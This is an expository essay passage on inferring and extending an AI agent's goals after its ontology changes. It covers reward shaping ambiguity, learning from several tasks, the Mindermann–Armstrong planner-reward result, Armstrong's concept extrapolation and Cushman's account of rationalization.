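Even if the Greek agent translated its old concepts soundly, it would still have to decide whether to press graphite into diamond. It never had this option before, so its record contains no case of taking or refusing it. Armstrong hoped that refitting would produce similar behaviour in similar circumstances and usefully extend the old motivation to the new situation.

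Any utility function that scores well in refitting makes the old actions probable in the old situations, so an agent that plans with it there will mostly do what it did before. But the agent could do this more easily by storing its old policy and following it. It needs the true reward, or something close to it, only if it is to extend its old goal to new situations. "Similar circumstances" must also include similar available actions. Once the agent can do something new, its behaviour is no longer guaranteed to be similar, even if nothing else has changed.

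### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

A reward function that is zero in every state fits any behaviour, because all actions are then equally good and whatever the agent did was optimal. The exponential rule largely excludes this reward function if the record is long and consistent, as it was in the corridor.

The exponential rule can't exclude potential shaping. Pick any number ψ(s) for each state s, and add this to the reward:

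u(s,a) = ψ(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) ψ(s′),

with the sum over all next states s′. The agent gains ψ for the state it is in and pays the expected, discounted ψ of the state it is about to enter. One step later it gets that payment back, on average. The net effect is that Q(s,a) rises by ψ(s) for every action a. The gaps between the actions stay the same, and the exponential rule depends only on the gaps.

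Two reward functions can also differ about situations that never arise under the agent's policy. The Greek agent's record doesn't show whether it values a pressed diamond as much as a mined one. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that shaping and differences about unvisited situations account for all the ambiguity if the environment is fixed and the agent follows a rule closely related to the exponential one.

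Shaping never changes what the agent does with its existing actions, but its formula contains their effects, p(s′|s,a), so it can change what the agent does when it gains new ones. Suppose the Greek agent digs at a seam where each dig yields a diamond (x) or a piece of quartz (y) with equal chance. With β = 1, it digs 73% of the time and rests otherwise, from which an observer infers that digging is worth 1 to it and resting 0. A reward of 1 for each crystal explains this, and so does a reward of 2 for diamond and 0 for quartz. If the agent then learns enough chemistry to choose which crystal it gets, it will be indifferent under the first reward and favour diamond under the second.

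| Reward for x | Reward for y | Value of digging | Value of x for certain | Value of y for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | −4 | 1 | 6 | −4 |

The change from (1, 1) to (2, 0) is a case of shaping, with ψ equal to 1 at x, −1 at y and 0 at the seam (ignoring discounting). The values of ψ at x and y cancel when the agent digs, but not when it goes straight to x. Its choices would then stay the same only if using the new method also carried a penalty of 1, which neither reward function includes.

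More digging at this seam would never show which row of the table is correct. But an agent with the rewards in the second row should give up as much as 1 to get a diamond for certain instead of digging, and an agent with the rewards in the last row should give up as much as 5. If the agent's prior treats the two crystals alike, the average reward for each is 1, so an agent that plans for the average, as Ramachandran and Amir recommend, will not care which crystal it gets. This default is sensible, but it comes entirely from the prior.

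### Learning from several tasks

A seam with a different mix of crystals could settle the question. Suppose three quarters of its crystals are diamonds, and the agent's behaviour shows that digging there was worth 1.5. Then x + y = 2 and 3x + y = 6, so x = 2 and y = 0. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), recent work has shown that behaviour in as few as two environments can resolve the ambiguity if actions have sufficiently different effects in them.

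The choice of environment matters as much as the amount of data. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment may leave the reward ambiguous for others. Its example uses two small grids with the same kinds of cells in different layouts. A learner taught in one grid recovers a reward that works in both, but a learner taught in the other can fail when it moves to the first.

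Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how fast an observer could learn a person's rewards if it could choose the tasks. In each state of their construction, the person can either stay or move to a reference state with a reward of 0. The observer adds a known bonus or penalty to the unknown reward for staying. If the person stays, the sum is at least zero, and if they leave, it is at most zero. Each task therefore halves the possible range of the reward, for all states at once. Ten tasks narrow a range from −1 to 1 down to a width of about 0.002. The only thing the observer can never learn is a constant added to every state's reward, which doesn't affect any choice.

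An observer that can't choose the tasks may never identify the reward, but it can still limit its mistakes. Amin and colleagues consider an observer that proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of optimal by more than ε, this counts as a mistake, and the observer sees the person's own behaviour. For a reward with d unknown components, their algorithm makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes. Any algorithm must make at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case.

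An agent that studies its past can't choose the tasks in its log, and nobody corrects its proposals. If it kept its old program, however, it could choose new tasks and run the program on them in a simulation. These simulations can't show a preference between things the old program doesn't distinguish. If the program classes both diamond and quartz as shiny crystals, it will choose between them at random, and the halving procedure will assign them equal rewards.

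Extra tasks can even make the inference worse when the observer is wrong about the agent's beliefs. Suppose the old agent wanted only diamond but believed every shiny crystal was diamond. The two seams seemed equally good to it, so it dug at both as if digging were worth 1. An observer who assumes that the agent knew the true proportions gets x + y = 2 and 3x + y = 4, and concludes that it valued both crystals at 1. The second seam has led the observer to a definite but wrong value for quartz, which the first seam alone left undetermined.

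In his 2025 doctoral thesis, Skalse studied such errors in general and gave necessary and sufficient conditions for how far an agent's policy can depart from each standard behaviour model before the model leads to wrong conclusions about the reward. He thinks some departure is inevitable with people, because fully explaining how human preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology.

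### Agents of unknown rationality

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer if it knows nothing about how the agent turns goals into actions. They represent this link by a planner p, a function that maps a reward function R to a policy. The observer knows the agent's whole policy π, so it can predict everything the agent does, and it looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

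Every possible R belongs to some such pair, because a planner can ignore the reward and return π. The table applies their examples to the Greek agent. The planner p_π always returns π, and the reward R_π is 1 for each action that π prescribes and 0 for any other. The greedy planner p_g maximises only the immediate reward, and the planner −p treats every reward as its negative. The last column shows what a competent agent would do if it adopted the inferred reward.

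| Pair | Reading of the old behaviour | With new options, the agent would |
|---|---|---|
| (p, R), the sensible pair | It wanted crystals and was fairly good at getting them | Make crystals |
| (p_π, 0) | It wanted nothing and collected crystals anyway | Have no reason to do anything |
| (p_g, R_π) | It wanted to perform exactly the actions it performed | Carry on as before |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | It hated those actions and always did what it hated most | Avoid its old actions |
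| (−p, −R) | It hated crystals and planned carefully to get them | Destroy crystals |

Mindermann and Armstrong show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't remove the odd ones. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If a program produces the sensible pair, a short addition makes it apply p to R, which gives π, and another short addition turns π into one of the three pairs built from it. These degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the sensible pair, and Mindermann and Armstrong argue that they are simpler. The pair with both signs reversed is about as complex as the sensible pair. The result depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name, but it holds for any language that can express these operations briefly.

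Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, because each planner-reward pair already reproduces the agent's whole policy. The observer needs assumptions about the planner or the reward that can't come from observation, which the paper calls normative assumptions.

An agent that knows its own planner already has such an assumption. If it knows that it planned competently for what it wanted, it can reject the planner that ignores rewards and both reversed planners. It can't reject R_π, the reward for following π, because a competent planner given that reward also returns π. In the corridor, the reward for pressing right was an R_π. An agent that adopted a goal of this kind would have no interest in new options.

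The theorem also has a consequence for ontologies, although Mindermann and Armstrong don't discuss them. The old planner accepted goals stated in the old ontology, so to find out what it would have done with a new utility function U₁, the agent must first translate U₁ into old terms. This translation is part of the planner that links U₁ to the behaviour, but the agent can't get it from knowing its old program. With enough freedom in the translation, a great many new goals will fit the past behaviour.

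### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was the commenter who told Taylor that ontologies didn't deserve separate work. He thought the bottleneck was goal inference, and he suspected that this problem was ill-posed. The 2018 theorem supports his suspicion, because it shows that even perfect knowledge of the policy doesn't determine the reward.

Christiano also thought that Taylor's project amounted to transferring human judgements to unfamiliar situations, and he expected mostly negative results there. He wanted to know when such transfer is possible before anyone built models of particular concepts. Taylor agreed that her problem was a case of transfer. She defended work on ontologies because solving easy versions of the problem would be useful for machines with concrete physical tasks, and because she saw few promising ways to attack goal inference directly.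 She thought a few researchers could plausibly produce useful models of something like diamond maximisation within a few years. Still, the exchange moved her towards looking for methods that avoid matching ontologies.

Christiano's point about transfer is the more damaging one for refitting. In the x-or-y example, no ontological confusion remains once the agent has learned its chemistry, because it knows exactly what diamond and quartz are. Its past behaviour still doesn't determine how much it should give up to get one of them.

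### From goal completion to concept extrapolation

Armstrong's later proposals use information from outside the record. In his 2016 post *Goal completion*, he suggested that programmers specify what they can of a goal and let the agent learn the rest from expert behaviour. His example is a rocket that has to dock with a space station 36 squares away. The penalty is 1 for each turn, 10 for accelerating by 2 units, which makes some passengers uncomfortable, and 1,000 for accelerating by 3, which kills some of them. The experts therefore accelerate gently and take 13 turns.

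An agent that knows which features matter will learn to accelerate gently from watching the experts. But it can't learn that killing passengers is a hundred times worse than making them uncomfortable, because the experts do neither. Armstrong suggests that actuaries could supply the trade-off between injury and death as part of the stated goal, or that the agent could watch experts in an emergency, such as a rush to deliver medicine, when accelerating by 2 is worth the discomfort. If the agent doesn't know that harsh acceleration matters, it has to guess the missing feature, and Armstrong warns that a search without a prior structure would overfit.

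An agent in an ontological crisis could combine this with refitting. It could use the parts of its old goal that translate securely as the stated part, and infer only the rest from its record. As the rocket example shows, it would still be missing any trade-off between options that the old agent always avoided or never had.

By 2022 Armstrong was working on the problem as "concept extrapolation". In an interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, he used "model splintering" for what happens when the concepts behind a goal break down, with changes of ontology as the extreme case. Some concepts have one clear successor in the new model, but others have several, such as temperature, which led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how heat feels. He thought the Greek elements of air and fire have no real successor.

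Armstrong's method was to generate several candidate extensions of a goal and then choose between them. In one test, an AI learned from pictures of smiling people labelled "happy" and unsmiling people labelled "sad", with the labels written on the images. It was later shown smiling faces labelled "sad". The AI was supposed to notice that the expression and the text no longer matched, and to produce one candidate goal based on each. Armstrong thought it was harder to generate the right extension than to choose it from the list. Refitting has the same problem, because it can only select a utility function that is already among the candidates.

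Armstrong suggested that an agent unsure which candidate goal is right should choose conservatively, for example by maximising the sum of the logarithms of the amounts it produces under each goal. Suppose an agent can make ten crystals and doesn't know whether its goal was to make diamond or quartz. If it makes x diamonds and y quartz crystals, log x + log y is largest when it makes five of each, so it produces some of whichever crystal was the goal. Armstrong called this a placeholder for a full method, and it fails when the candidate goals are opposites.

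Filan pressed Armstrong with the example of someone who has always wanted a high bank balance. One possible extension of that preference is that they will want a low balance once some irrelevant count, such as the length of the Bitcoin blockchain, passes a level it has never reached before. Nothing in their past behaviour contradicts this. Armstrong replied that a preference about to reverse should leave some trace in what people do or say, and that without one the agent should ignore the possibility, as scientists ignore the idea that a law of nature will flip tomorrow. He argued similarly that the preferences of the people who first collected diamonds are clear enough in their original setting, and that there is no reason for them to flip suddenly outside it.

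This is a good argument against perverse extensions. It is weaker in the x-or-y case, where none of the candidates involves a sudden flip and the agent never faced the choice. Armstrong acknowledged in the interview that one can't infer values from observations without assumptions. He expected to take some of these assumptions from people's opinions about how their own preferences should develop, but the Greek agent might have no such opinions on record.

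### Desires as a useful fiction

All these methods try to recover or extend a goal that the agent really had. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) argues that people often infer from their own behaviour desires they never had, and benefit from adopting them. Someone who jumps back from a snake by instinct may conclude that she wants to keep away from snakes. Her explanation is false, because that desire didn't cause the jump. Adopting the desire is still useful, because many snakes are dangerous and natural selection shaped the instinct to avoid them.

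The adopted beliefs and desires can then guide choices that the original behaviour didn't cover. In Fiji, a taboo keeps pregnant and nursing women from eating certain seafood, most of which is toxic. Most mothers obey because it is the custom. A mother who concludes from her own behaviour that the food is dangerous can also decide not to feed it to her baby or a sick relative.

Cushman describes this process as a form of inverse reinforcement learning and uses the same Bayesian formula for it. He stresses that it can work even if the observer is wrong about how the behaviour arose. If he is right, refitting may still work even though it falsely assumes that the old agent planned with the new ontology. But the assumption is useful only if something else made the behaviour good. For people, that is evolution, culture or learned habit. An artificial agent that acquired its policy through training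 could have a counterpart, because its behaviour may reflect lessons that it never represented as goals. The behaviour of an agent that calculated every action from an explicit utility function contains no such lessons.

The direct evidence that people change their desires in this way is modest. Sharot and colleagues (2010) tricked people into believing they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, and the supposed choice shifted their preferences by only 0.06 points on a six-point scale. Cushman answers that such experiments deliberately make the choice arbitrary, so people have little to learn from it.

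In a commentary published with the article, Stephen and Jonathan Weinberg object that the process will fail in areas far from those that shaped the behaviour. They give the example of a worker who saves little for retirement because he unconsciously copies older colleagues, who could rely on generous pensions. His own pension will probably be smaller, so if he infers from his behaviour that he has no need to save, he makes a very costly error and gets no feedback until it is too late. The Weinbergs expect the same problem with education and marriage, where people also make few decisions and each matters a great deal.

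Cushman agrees that instincts, norms and habits now go out of date faster than ever, and that if evolution fixed the balance between them and reasoning, it is hard to imagine that the balance is still right. But he replies that people may adjust it by judging which of these influences to trust in each situation. He leaves open how they do this. The Greek agent would need the same kind of judgement to decide whether its habits with stones from the ground are any guide to pressing graphite.
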